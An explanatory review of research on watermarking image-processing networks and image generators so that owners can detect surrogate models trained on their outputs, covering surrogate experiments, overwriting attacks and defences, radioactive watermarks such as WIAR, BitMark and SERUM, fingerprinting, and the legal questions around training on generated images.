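Gaussian Shading and SynthID help trace a picture to the service that made it. A competitor may instead want to imitate the network behind the service, and can do so by training a surrogate model on enough of the network's pictures. In *Model Watermarking for Image Processing Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) proposed the first watermark meant to expose such copies of image-processing networks, which take in a picture and return an altered version.

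### Taking the weights or imitating the results

Suppose a company sells a service that removes the ribs from chest X-rays to give a clearer view of the lungs. Its network was expensive to train because every training example must pair an X-ray with a rib-free version that is correct at every pixel.

A thief who breaks into the company's servers can take the weights. The stolen network works immediately, and the thief can disguise it by fine-tuning or pruning it (deleting the least important weights). Earlier researchers had tried to identify stolen classifiers by hiding a mark in the weights or training the network to give odd answers to secret inputs. Zhang and colleagues argue that a company that never hands out its model can protect the weights with ordinary encryption.

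Encryption doesn't stop a competitor who uses the service as a customer. The competitor uploads thousands of X-rays, saves the results and trains a new network to reproduce them from the X-rays. The new network may have a different architecture, and its weights are trained from scratch, so a mark in the company's weights would not carry over. The researchers put the mark in the service's outputs because those are all the competitor copies.

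### Why a surrogate learns the mark

Let $a$ be an uploaded picture and $b$ the network's result. The company adds the same faint pattern $\delta$ to every result before sending it out. The competitor then trains a surrogate $S$ on the pairs $(a, b+\delta)$, typically by reducing the squared error:

$$L(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert S(a)-(b+\delta)\rVert^2\right]$$

A surrogate that reproduced $b$ perfectly but left out the mark would have a loss of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. If it added $\delta$ to its output, the loss would fall to zero.

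The argument also works for imperfect copies. Suppose that $S(a)=b+e+c\,\delta$, where $e$ is the surrogate's own mistake and $c$ is how much of the mark it has learned. If the mistakes are unrelated to the mark, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert e\rVert^2\right]+(1-c)^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

which is smallest when $c=1$, however large the mistakes are.

This shows that a surrogate reaches its lowest loss by learning the mark, but not that training will achieve this, and learning the mark reduces the loss only slightly. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the researchers' X-ray mark changed the pictures by a mean squared error of about 1. A rib-removal network that they trained without a mark had an error of about 171. If a surrogate of that quality failed to learn the mark, its loss would rise by only about 0.6%. The mark is easier to learn because it pushes the surrogate in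 the same direction every time, while the surrogate's mistakes vary from picture to picture.

For the same reason, the mark must not vary between results. If half of the results contained $\delta$ and the other half $-\delta$, the best surrogate would add no mark. A company could still give each customer a different mark, as long as the competitor collected all the pictures through one account.

### Hiding a logo and reading it back

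Traditional invisible watermarks carry only tens of bits. Zhang and colleagues wanted to hide a whole image, such as a company logo, so they trained one network to embed it and another to extract it. The embedding network adapts its changes to each picture, so $b+\delta$ is a simplified description of it.

Training penalises the embedding network for visible changes in three ways. The first penalty measures pixel differences between the marked and unmarked pictures, and the second measures differences in the features that an image-recognition network extracts from them. The third uses a network called a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones, and penalises the embedding network when the discriminator identifies its pictures as marked.

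The extractor $R$ takes a picture and should return the logo $w$ if the picture is marked. If it saw only marked pictures in training, it could simply learn to return the logo every time. The researchers therefore also gave it unmarked pictures, for which the right answer was a blank image $w_0$. With equal weights, its loss is

$$\sum_{x\ \text{marked}}\lVert R(x)-w\rVert^2+\sum_{x\ \text{unmarked}}\lVert R(x)-w_0\rVert^2+\sum_{x,y\ \text{marked}}\lVert R(x)-R(y)\rVert^2$$

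The last term rewards the extractor for returning the same logo from every marked picture. When the researchers left out the second term, the extractor found logos in unmarked pictures. When they left out the third, it recovered only a very weak logo, or none, from a surrogate's pictures.

An extractor trained this way can read the mark in the company's own pictures but usually not in a surrogate's, because the surrogate reproduces the mark imperfectly. The researchers therefore added a second training stage, in which the company trains its own surrogate on marked pictures, as a competitor would, and fine-tunes the extractor on that surrogate's output. Only the extractor changes, so a company could do this even after releasing millions of marked pictures.

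### Tests on rain and ribs

The researchers tested the method on removing rain from photographs and ribs from X-rays. For the rain test, they added artificial rain to 12,100 photographs. They used 6,000 to train the watermarking networks, another 6,000 to train the surrogates and the last 100 for testing. They split 6,100 X-rays into sets of 3,000, 3,000 and 100 for the same purposes. They used the original photographs, and X-rays from which an existing algorithm had removed the ribs, to represent the output of a commercial service. They hid an image of a colourful flower in the photographs and the logo of an AI conference in the X-rays.

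An extraction counted as a success if the normalised correlation between the extracted image and the true one was above 0.95:

$$\mathrm{NC}=\frac{\langle R(x),w\rangle}{\lVert R(x)\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the two images match apart from overall brightness. For a logo on a white background, the threshold is less strict than it seems. If white counts as 1 and black as 0, a completely white image scores 0.95 against a logo that is about 90% white.

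The first table gives the success rates for surrogates with four architectures, all trained to reduce squared error. A UNet is a network with shortcuts that carry fine detail from its early layers to its later ones.

| Surrogate's architecture | X-rays | Rain | Either task, without the second stage | Traditional 64-bit mark, either task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 92% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
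| Residual network, 9 blocks | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Residual network, 16 blocks | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| UNet | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The UNet row is the easiest test because the company's practice surrogate in the second stage was also a UNet trained on squared error. The other three rows are more impressive, since a company wouldn't know which architecture a competitor had chosen.

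The competitor may also choose a different training loss. A perceptual loss compares the features of two pictures instead of their pixels, and an adversarial loss uses a discriminator. The second table covers UNet surrogates.

| Surrogate's training loss | X-rays | Rain | X-rays, without the second stage | Rain, without the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
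| Absolute error and adversarial | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Squared error | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Squared error and adversarial | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Perceptual | 88% | 86% | 0% | 24% |
| Perceptual and adversarial | 92% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The lower scores for perceptual loss fit the $b+\delta$ argument, because a surrogate that doesn't have to match every pixel is penalized less for leaving out a faint pattern. The results without the second stage are erratic. When the same group repeated the rain test with squared error and an adversarial loss for a 2021 paper, the success rate was 0% instead of 100%. The second test used different photographs for the surrogate, but such a large change suggests that the results can depend heavily on the particular training run.

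### A missing control

The second stage could have had a flaw that these tables would not reveal. In training, every surrogate picture the extractor saw was marked, and every unmarked picture came from the original datasets. The extractor could therefore have learned to return the logo whenever it detected the faint traces that neural networks leave in their output, even if the picture was unmarked. To rule this out, the researchers needed to test surrogates trained on unmarked pictures.

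Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *High-frequency Matters*, found that the worry was partly justified. After the second stage, their reproduction of the extractor returned the owner's image even from pictures that contained only somebody else's hidden mark. A company that followed the 2020 procedure exactly might therefore have accused an innocent competitor. They fixed this by adding output from an unmarked surrogate to the second stage and training the extractor to return a blank for it. The extractor still recovered the mark from all the test pictures made by marked surrogates, in two tasks and with two architectures, which shows that surrogates do learn the mark.

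As with the Getty marks, even a correct match does not show where the training pictures came from. For example, a university's network could learn the mark from rib-free X-rays that a hospital had published.

### A more realistic competitor

In the 2020 rain test, the surrogate's training photographs came from the same collection as the company's. *Deep Model Intellectual Property Protection via Deep Watermarking* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from a different collection for the surrogate, and the extractor still succeeded on 99–100% of the rain pictures. The researchers also trained a small classifier to check whether an extracted image was the right one, and it accepted some noisy logos that the correlation test rejected. For X-ray surrogates trained with perceptual and adversarial losses, the success rate was 71% by correlation and 94% by the classifier.

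A poor copy may escape detection. When the researchers varied the size of the plain convolutional network, the mark was readable in only 3% of the pictures from the smallest version, compared with 99% from the largest. But the smallest version also failed to remove the ribs properly, so it would have done the company little harm.

The 2021 paper also tested HiDDeN, an earlier neural watermark, with a 64-bit payload. HiDDeN failed on all four architectures, probably because its developers had trained it to survive edits to a picture rather than reproduction of the picture by a second network. One pair of Zhang and colleagues' networks could handle ten different logos, which would let a company mark each release of its model differently. They could also train a rain-removal network to add the mark to its own output, with almost no loss of quality.

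All these surrogates learned from matching pairs, and each performed one narrow task in which each input has a nearly fixed output. An image generator can produce many different pictures from the same prompt, so the results don't carry over directly to text-to-image surrogates. The competitor also mostly trained on the pictures unaltered. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not robust enough if the competitor randomly crops or resizes the pictures first, which developers often do in ordinary training.

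### A second mark over the first

A more active competitor can add another hidden mark to the service's pictures before training on them. This is called overwriting, and it requires no access to the company's networks. When Zhang and colleagues tried it with three different marks in 2021, the extractor's success rate, measured by correlation, fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained a new extractor on pictures overwritten with any of 90 other marks, which brought the rate back to at least 99%.

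Chen and colleagues studied the attack in more detail and found that it reduced the success rate on surrogates to between 0% and 10%, apparently because the first mark sits mostly in the picture's finest detail, where the second mark disturbs it. They consider the loss of picture quality negligible to the eye, but in one of their two tasks a standard measure of structural similarity fell from 0.87 to 0.61, a large drop.

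Their defence trains the watermarking networks alongside an overwriting network, so that the extractor learns to find the original mark under a new one. In all four tests on surrogates, the success rate returned to 100%. However, these tests used the kind of attack that the defence was trained against, and the researchers warn that a competitor could still erase the mark by changing the fine detail in another way. They suggest moving the mark to the picture's broader features, which are harder to change without visible damage, although the mark is also harder to hide there.

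Even if the first mark survives overwriting, the competitor's extractor will find the competitor's mark in the surrogate's pictures, so both sides can claim to own the model. Zhang and colleagues leave this dispute to a separate protocol. The company could point out that pictures from its own service contain only its own mark, which would be odd if it had copied the competitor's model. Dated records of both marks would be more convincing.

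### Watermarks for GANs

Later researchers applied the idea to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make pictures that a discriminator can't tell from real ones. CycleGAN, for example, can learn to turn photographs into Monet-style paintings from a collection of each, without matching pairs. In *CycleGANWM*, Lin, Tondi and colleagues (2022) put a 200-bit payload in such a generator by penalising it during training whenever a fixed reading network misread the payload in its pictures.

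A competitor can use the finished CycleGAN to produce the matching pairs that its developers never had. In Lin and colleagues' tests, surrogates trained on such pairs reproduced 70–78% of the payload bits. The owner already knows the payload and only has to recognise it, so this accuracy is less of a problem than it would be for reading an unknown message. The researchers required 120 of the 200 bits to match, and even the weakest surrogate averaged about 140. At a false positive rate of 1%, they missed at most 0.4% of the surrogates' pictures.

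Fei, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs*, tried to make ownership provable when a generator's weights are stolen as well as when another model imitates it. They repeatedly added random noise to the generator's weights during training and required the mark to stay readable. This favours weights that can change slightly without much damage to the mark. When they fine-tuned a marked face generator, bit accuracy was still above 80% after about 5,000 steps, whereas about 100 steps removed the marks of two earlier methods.

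The same method also helped against imitation, but less so. Surrogates of a marked CycleGAN kept about 79% of a 100-bit payload when trained on squared error alone, and about 72% when an adversarial loss was added. The two earlier methods kept 66–74%. The owner needs 74 matching bits to keep false matches below one in a million, so a single picture from the surrogates that kept less of the payload would often have too few.

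The owner can combine the bits read from several pictures. Ten pictures give 1,000 bits, of which a surrogate with 72% accuracy should match about 720, while a threshold of about 576 matches keeps the same false positive rate. But combining pictures also makes a false positive more likely if the reading network is biased. If its output matched the payload 58% of the time on unmarked pictures, ten of them would average 580 matches and usually pass.

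The two papers report conflicting results on whether a CycleGAN can pick up a mark simply by training on marked pictures, an approach Yu and colleagues had proposed for other GANs. Lin and colleagues got a bit accuracy of about 50%, no better than chance, while Fei and colleagues got 95.8%. Lin's group used a payload twice as long, which may explain part of the gap. Without matching pairs, the $b+\delta$ argument doesn't apply, and the generator has to learn the mark only if the discriminator detects that it is missing.

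### Proving where a text-to-image model came from

Model ownership verification means testing whether a suspect model derives from a protected one, although the test doesn't determine who legally owns the model.

Two methods from 2026 do this for text-to-image models, mainly to catch people who have taken the weights. *Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that its pictures of cats and dogs look normal to people but slightly mislead a private classifier. To test a suspect model, the verifier adds random noise to its weights many times, generates pictures from each noisy version and counts how often the classifier makes the intended mistake. In one set of tests, the marked model's rate was about 100%, well above the threshold of 42.6%. The rate was 12.5% for an unmarked reference model and at most 31.2% for unrelated models.

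Averaging over many noisy versions makes the result change only gradually as the weights change. The researchers can therefore calculate a distance within which no change to the weights can bring the rate below the threshold. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, but the mark usually survived ordinary fine-tuning anyway.

The verifier needs a copy of the suspect model to add the noise, perhaps through a court order. If the thief offers the model only through a website, the verifier has to check its pictures without the noise, and so without any guarantee. Qi and colleagues call this weaker version highly effective because it also survived fine-tuning. But when they altered the weights to remove the mark, detection without the noise fell to 0% even at the smallest change they tested. With the noise, detection was still 96.5% at the largest change.

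Fingerprints, by contrast, require no change to the protected model, so an owner can use them for a model that is already public. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation*, look for unusual prompts that make a model produce nearly the same picture every time, whatever the random starting noise. This often happens when the model has memorised a training picture. The owner collects four such prompts, gives each to the suspect model four times and measures how similar the pictures are. The test compares their average similarity $\bar{s}$ with the scores of 50 ordinary prompts on the owner's model, which have mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$:

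$$t=\frac{\bar{s}-\mu_0}{\sigma_0\sqrt{1+1/50}}$$

A large $t$ means the suspect model repeats itself far more than chance would explain. The 16 requests look like ordinary use, and the owner needs access only to the website. If the owner deposits the prompts with a third party before releasing the model, a rival can't easily make an earlier claim.

Huang and colleagues trained four small models on the same pictures with the same settings, changing only the random seeds. Each model's fingerprints matched only that model. This is good evidence that fingerprints can distinguish models even when they were trained on the same data.

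For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the fingerprints survived pruning, compression of the weights and rewording of the prompts, but also matched three related models. Qi and colleagues say that one of these, version 1.5, had the same starting point as 1.4 and differed only in how long it was trained. A match may therefore mean that two models were developed from the same earlier model, not that one developer copied the other. The reported probabilities of a chance match, some below one in a billion billion, depend on a bell curve fitted to just 50 prompts, so they should not be taken literally.

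Neither group tested surrogates trained on a model's pictures. The *Cert-LAS* guarantee can't cover them, because a new network's weights are not a small change from the original's. A fingerprint might carry over if the competitor happened to collect pictures for the same unusual prompts, but that is unlikely if the owner keeps the prompts secret.

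## Training a rival generator on watermarked images

Developers train new text-to-image generators on other generators' pictures, even though a prompt has no single correct image for a surrogate to copy. Some publish the collections they use.

In *ShareGPT-4o-Image*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe making 91,000 pictures with OpenAI's GPT-4o to pass its abilities on to an open model, Janus-Pro. They fine-tuned Janus-Pro on the pictures for six hours on one machine with eight graphics processors. Its score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures match their prompts, rose from 0.76 to 0.80. It also learned to edit existing pictures, which it was not built to do, and slightly outscored open editing models trained on a million or more examples.

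Apple has published a larger collection, *Pico-Banana-400K* (Qian, Bocek-Rivele and colleagues, 2025). Google's Nano Banana model made nearly 400,000 edits of real photographs for it, and Google's Gemini models wrote the instructions and graded the results. The dataset cost about $100,000, or roughly 26 cents an example. *Echo-4o* (2025) mentions an older collection, JourneyDB, with four million pictures from several generators.

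The best-known commercial case is Adobe's Firefly, which Adobe promoted as a "commercially safe" alternative to generators trained on pictures from across the internet. Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) reported that Firefly's training data included pictures made by those rivals. AI-generated pictures, some of them from Midjourney, made up about 5% of the data, according to The Decoder.

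### A broken promise or an infringed copyright

OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and Stability AI all forbid customers to train competing models on their services' output, according to *RAPID* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). A published dataset of such output doesn't prove that anyone broke these terms, because the provider may have given permission or may not regard a university's research model as a competitor.

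Terms of service are a contract, so a provider can normally enforce them only against people who agreed to them. If Bob posts 10,000 pictures from Alice's service online, and a company that has never had an account trains a generator on them, the company isn't bound by Alice's terms. Adobe may have been in a similar position if Midjourney's customers sold pictures they had generated to Adobe's stock library.

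Copyright applies even if the copier never agreed to anything, but someone must own it. In the United States, a picture made by prompts alone may have no copyright owner, and OpenAI's terms give any rights to the customer. Alice may therefore have a contract claim against a customer but no copyright to enforce against anybody else. Even if Bob owns the copyright in his pictures, a court would still have to decide whether training on them infringes it. The London judgment on Getty's photographs did not settle that question.

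Harvard's Rebecca Tushnet, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe's 'Ethical' Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024), thought that training on AI-generated content probably didn't make Firefly less commercially safe, but that it did undermine the idea that Firefly was different from its competitors.

Terms of use don't physically prevent anyone from collecting pictures. A provider can look for suspicious bulk use, but Wang and colleagues point out that a rival can spread its requests over many accounts and mix them with ordinary requests. They propose fine-tuning the generator's decoder so that its pictures look normal but make poor training material. A watermark can help only after the rival has trained its model, and only if that model has learned to reproduce the watermark.

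### Following a mark from one model to the next

Meintz and colleagues tested whether watermarks are radioactive in this sense. Model 1 generates marked pictures and model 2 trains on them. The investigator no longer has those pictures and can't look inside model 2, but can ask it for new pictures and run the watermark detector on them.

In the main test on latent diffusion models, both models were versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1. The researchers fine-tuned all of model 2's image-generating network on marked pictures for ten passes. They tested Stable Signature, which adds its mark in the decoder, and Tree-Ring and PRC, which add theirs in the starting noise. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detectors found each mark in 100% of model 1's pictures and 1% of model 2's, which is no better than chance. The marks still did not carry over when the researchers trained model 2 on a single marked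 picture for 800 passes.

### Where the marks disappear

Some watermarks are lost before they reach the part of the model that learns. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder (the networks that compress and decode images) keeps one number for every 48 in the original and discards fine detail. Meintz and colleagues tested its effect on Recipe, a method that watermarks training images. Compressing and decoding these images, without any training, reduced detection from 100% to 1%. The tokenizers of two autoregressive models had the same effect on RivaGAN, a watermark added to finished images.

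The Stable Signature, Tree-Ring and PRC watermarks survived Stable Diffusion's autoencoder intact, so they must have been lost during training or generation. Meintz and colleagues attribute the loss to the process of adding and removing noise in latent space, but do not explain in detail how this removes the watermarks.

For Tree-Ring and PRC, part of the reason is probably that the detector looks for the noise a picture started from. Training mixes each latent with new random noise, so model 2 is never trained on model 1's starting noise, and it starts its own pictures from unmarked noise. PRC also varies its pattern from picture to picture in a way that looks random without the key, whereas the $b+\delta$ argument from the surrogate experiments requires a repeating pattern.

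Stable Signature does repeat its payload, so its failure is more surprising. The mark may have affected the training loss too little for model 2 to learn it in ten passes. Model 2 may also have learned a distorted version of the mark that the standard detector can't read. In the 2020 experiments, most surrogates' marks were unreadable until Zhang and colleagues retrained the extractor on a surrogate's pictures. Meintz and colleagues describe no such retraining, so a score of 1% shows only that the standard detector fails.

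Other results suggest that diffusion models can learn some watermarks. When Meintz and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on pixels, without an autoencoder, the detector found Tree-Ring in 80% of its pictures. These were only 32 pixels wide, too small for most commercial uses. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, put a fixed message into the latents and continued training a diffusion model on them. The model learned to add the mark itself, and latent marks were easier to teach than pixel marks. These developers, however, wanted the model to learn the mark and trained it for 100,000 steps.

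### Counting green tokens

If a provider makes some of an autoregressive model's tokens more likely, a rival's model trained on the resulting images should learn the change, because training pushes a model to match the frequencies in its data. Meintz and colleagues based a watermark called WIAR on this idea, adapting a method for marking text.

Before the model picks a token, the software computes a number from the preceding tokens and uses it to divide the codebook at random into a green list and a red list. It then adds a small bonus $\delta$ to the score of every green token. If $\ell_k$ is the model's original score for token $k$, its new probability is

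$$p_k=\frac{e^{\ell_k+\delta g_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j+\delta g_j}}$$

where $g_k$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. Suppose that 25% of the codebook is green and the model considers every token equally likely. With a bonus of 2, it will pick a green token about 71% of the time. A real model has strong preferences, so the effect is smaller.

To check a picture, the detector converts it back into tokens, recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the generator itself. If the picture has $T$ tokens, a share $\gamma$ of the codebook is green and the detector counts $G$ green tokens, the test is

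$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

A 256-by-256-pixel picture from VAR, one of the models in the study, has 680 tokens. With a 25% green list, an unmarked picture should have about 170 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 11.3. Reaching $z=4$ requires 216 green tokens, or about 32% of the total. If the tokens' colours are independent, an unmarked picture should have that many only about 3 times in 100,000.

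The weak point is converting pictures back into tokens. When the researchers converted pictures from RAR, the other type of model they tested, only about 65% of the tokens came back unchanged. A token's colour depends on the token before it, so both must be unchanged, which happens about 42% of the time if the errors are independent. In the idealised example, the green share is 46 percentage points above normal when model 1 generates the picture. After conversion, it is only about 19 points above normal, which is the most model 2 can learn. Detection requires converting model 2's own pictures too, which reduces the excess to about 8 points. A RAR picture has only 256 tokens, so model 2's pictures would average about 85 green tokens, fewer than the 92 required for $z=4$.

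In the experiments, model 2 trained on 40,000 marked pictures for ten passes. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 90–97% of model 1's pictures and 29–38% of model 2's. The rate for model 2 is far above chance, but the mark passed only between models of the same type. It did not pass from RAR to VAR, from VAR to RAR, or from either to Stable Diffusion, even when model 2 trained repeatedly on a single marked picture. Different models use different encoders and codebooks, so a preference for certain RAR tokens does not carry over to VAR's codebook, and a rival could unintentionally avoid the watermark by choosing another architecture.

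### Marking bits instead of tokens

Kerner, Meintz and colleagues (2025), in *BitMark for Infinity*, designed a watermark for Infinity, an autoregressive model that builds each token from 32 separately predicted bits. One wrong bit changes the token. After conversion to an image and back, only 2.4% of tokens were unchanged, compared with 77.4% of bits, so the researchers put the watermark in the bits.

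BitMark nudges each bit to differ from the one before it, which makes the pairs 01 and 10 (the "green" pairs) more common than 00 and 11. Making more 1s or 0s doesn't work, because Infinity's autoencoder restores the balance. In one test, 57.6% of the pairs in marked pictures were green, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The bias is small, but a picture has about 326,000 pairs, so the $z$-score is about 87.

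Kerner and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of Infinity on 1,000 pictures marked with BitMark for five passes, and the detector found the mark in 99.7% of the copy's pictures. The mark also carried over to Stable Diffusion 2.1, with a detection rate of 98.9%, so neither the autoencoder nor latent training necessarily destroys a watermark. They attribute the result to changes at every scale, from the picture's broad layout to its fine detail. BitMark carried over less well to VAR (24–26%) and RAR (3–4%).

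The coin-flip assumption is again too optimistic. In one collection of 1,000 unmarked pictures, $z$ averaged 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.74, instead of 0 and 1. If those scores follow a bell curve, nearly 3% of unmarked pictures would score above 4, about a thousand times as many as the formula predicts. Kerner and colleagues mainly want to help a company keep its own output out of its next training set. A false positive there means losing one usable picture, which is much less serious than falsely accusing a competitor.

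### SERUM's fixed pattern

In March 2026, Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026), in *SERUM*, reported a radioactive watermark for latent diffusion models. The provider chooses one grid of random numbers, $A$, and mixes it into the starting noise $\eta$ of every picture:

$$\eta'=\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta+\sqrt{\alpha}\,A$$

The researchers used $\alpha=0.5$, so the fixed pattern and the fresh noise have equal weight. The detector compresses the picture with Stable Diffusion's encoder and passes the latent to a small neural network trained on marked and unmarked pictures to recognize the traces the pattern leaves. It doesn't run the generator backwards to estimate the noise. Checking 5,000 pictures takes two and a half minutes, compared with about two hours for some methods that do.

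This design probably explains why the mark carries over. The starting noise affects a picture's layout, so a fixed pattern should push all the pictures slightly in the same direction. Model 2 can learn that tendency from their latents without knowing the noise, and the detector looks for it in the same place. *RaMark* (2026) argues similarly that a mark in tables of generated data survives retraining if it is part of the data's overall distribution, because a model that imitates the data well has to reproduce the mark.

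The disadvantage is that the mark is less secret. Any two marked starting grids have a correlation of about 0.5, not far below the 0.64 that exposed Gaussian Shading when the provider reused a keystream. Somebody who estimates the noise behind many pictures could probably find the pattern. A provider can avoid this problem by using a fresh keystream for each picture, but then a rival's model trained on those pictures would learn little of the mark.

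The researchers trained other models on 5,000 marked pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The table compares the results with the earlier ones, all at a false positive rate of 1%. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own weights unchanged.

| Watermark | Model 1 | Model 2 | Detected in model 2's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature, Tree-Ring, PRC | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1% |
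| WIAR | VAR or RAR | Same type | 29–38% |
| WIAR | VAR or RAR | The other type, or Stable Diffusion | 1% |
| BitMark | Infinity | Infinity | 99.7% |
| BitMark | Infinity | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 98.9% |
| BitMark | Infinity | VAR | 24–26% |
| BitMark | Infinity | RAR | 3–4% |
| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.4, LoRA | 52.3% |
| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.4, full fine-tuning | 77.1% |
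| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SANA, full fine-tuning | 96.8% |

The SANA result is the most impressive of the SERUM tests, because SANA belongs to a different family of diffusion models. Kociszewski and colleagues also guarded against memorisation. A model that reproduced its training pictures would reproduce their marks too, and would seem more radioactive than it was. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, they used the version with the lowest loss on 1,000 pictures held out of training. With full fine-tuning, this was after about five passes through the data. SANA showed no sign of memorisation, so they used its final version.

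However, the experiment lacks the same control as the 2020 surrogate tests. The researchers set the detection threshold on clean images, but describe no test of a model trained on unmarked pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The detector may therefore respond partly to some other effect of fine-tuning, though this is less likely because it learned from both marked and unmarked Stable Diffusion pictures.

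### When only some of the pictures are marked

In all these experiments, model 2 started from an existing model and trained only on marked pictures. A commercial developer would probably mix marked pictures with others, as Adobe did.

Nobody in these studies measured the effect of mixing, but a simple model gives an idea of it. Suppose that model 2 reproduces the mark in proportion to its share $p$ of the training data. If the detector catches a share $d$ of the pictures from a model trained only on marked ones, and has a false positive rate of $f$, it will flag a share

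$$f+p(d-f)$$

of model 2's pictures. With SERUM's result for SANA and Adobe's 5%, this comes to 5.8%. No single flagged picture would mean much, since about one in six would be a false alarm. But in 1,000 pictures, the investigator would expect 58 flags instead of 10, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

Testing many pictures also makes WIAR's 29% detection rate much more useful. If a detector with a 1% false positive rate checks 100 independent unmarked pictures, the chance that it flags ten or more is less than one in ten million. It would typically flag about 29 of 100 pictures from a model that had learned the mark.

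A large test can detect a faint watermark even when the detection rate barely changes. Suppose training on marked pictures raises model 2's average detector score by a tenth of a standard deviation. The detection rate would rise only from 1% to 1.3%, which looks like chance, but the average score over 5,000 pictures would be about seven standard errors above normal. Meintz and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion therefore don't rule out a faint trace of the watermark.

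The number of pictures needed rises quickly as the marked share of the training data falls. Based on SERUM's result for SANA, reaching an excess of four standard deviations takes about 1,700 pictures if 1% is marked, and about 170,000 if 0.1% is. The estimate could be too high or too low, because a model might not learn a rare mark at all, or might reproduce it mainly for the kinds of prompts that came with marked pictures.

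Testing more pictures can't correct a wrong false positive rate. If 1% of the training data is marked, the detector should flag about 2% of model 2's pictures. It would flag just as many from an innocent model if its false positive rate on that model's pictures were 2% instead of 1%. Likewise, BitMark's 3–4% detection rate in RAR may be a faint trace of the mark, or RAR's pictures may set off the detector more often even without the mark.

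### Evidence against a commercial model

A provider who suspects a competitor therefore needs to know how the detector behaves on similar models that never trained on marked pictures. *Training Data Provenance Verification* (2025) examines the same kind of accusation. In one comparison, a test for training on Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures flagged 32 of 64 models trained on them and 32 of 64 models trained on real data, so it did no better than chance.

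The best control might be an older version of the competitor's model, trained before the provider introduced the watermark. It would probably share many of the new model's quirks but could not have learned the watermark.

A provider can also test the same pictures with decoy keys. Suppose a secret key determines WIAR's green lists. If the real key yields more green tokens in the competitor's pictures than any of 999 random decoys, the chance of that result is one in a thousand if the pictures have no connection to the key. An oddity in the pictures should affect the decoys as much as the real key. For SERUM, each decoy would be another noise pattern with its own trained detector. The method doesn't work for BitMark, which has only two equally good lists of pairs, each the reverse of the other. Two companies using the same list also couldn't tell their marks apart.

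The provider should deposit the key, the detector and the threshold with a third party before testing the competitor's model. Otherwise, the competitor could argue that the provider tried many detectors until one produced the desired result.

None of these experiments used SynthID, which Nano Banana's pictures presumably carry, so the results don't show whether a model trained on Apple's dataset would reproduce Google's mark. Google began attaching Content Credentials to pictures from a newer version, Nano Banana Pro, in November 2025, but a model that learns only from pixels can't learn metadata.

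*HMARK* describes a watermark in a model's output as strong evidence that the model trained on marked images. That is reasonable with good controls, but like the Getty marks, the watermark doesn't show how the developer got those images. The developer may even have fine-tuned an open model that had already learned the mark. To prove a breach of its terms, the provider has to trace the training images to a customer.

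Giving each account a different mark might help identify the rival. SERUM can distinguish 9,045 accounts by assigning each a different pair from a set of 135 noise patterns. If a rival collected all its pictures through one account, its model might learn that account's pair. However, Kociszewski and colleagues tested radioactivity with only a single pattern. If the pictures came from thousands of accounts, each pattern would occur in only about 1.5% of them, and the pairs would no longer identify an account. The provider's records might then be more useful, since few ordinary customers request 91,000 pictures.

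## Fine-tuning on an artist's watermarked pictures

Suppose an illustrator posts 40 watercolours of foxes on a portfolio website. Somebody downloads them, fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on them and sells new fox pictures in the same style. The illustrator can see the new pictures but not the model or its training data. *Protect-Your-IP* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with portraits and proposes that owners put an invisible mark in their pictures before posting them, then look for the mark in any suspicious pictures they find.

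Other tools try to prevent imitation. Glaze, for example, alters an artist's pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong style. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) object in *DIAGNOSIS* that this also spoils training the artist has allowed. A watermark should leave training almost unaffected and provide evidence afterwards.

### Marking pictures that already exist

Unlike a generator's output, the illustrator's pictures already exist, so they can only take a post-hoc mark. The illustrator has only 40 pictures, whereas tests of generators' own marks trained the second model on between 1,000 and 40,000. The imitator may also mix the illustrator's pictures with other people's pictures of foxes.

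As with generators' own marks, the mark has to survive Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, and the model then has to learn it. But a small training set helps, because the imitator may train only on the illustrator's pictures.

### One pattern for every picture

Diffusion models were already known to reproduce visible marks, such as Getty's banners. In 2023 several groups found that they can also reproduce invisible ones. Ditria and Drummond (2023), in *Hey That's Mine! Imperceptible Watermarks are Preserved in Diffusion Generated Outputs*, trained a network to produce 128 patterns and a decoder to tell them apart. They blended one pattern, at 2.5% strength, into every picture of an aeroplane in a collection of small pictures with ten kinds of subject. Then they trained a diffusion model on the whole collection and generated 12,800 new pictures.

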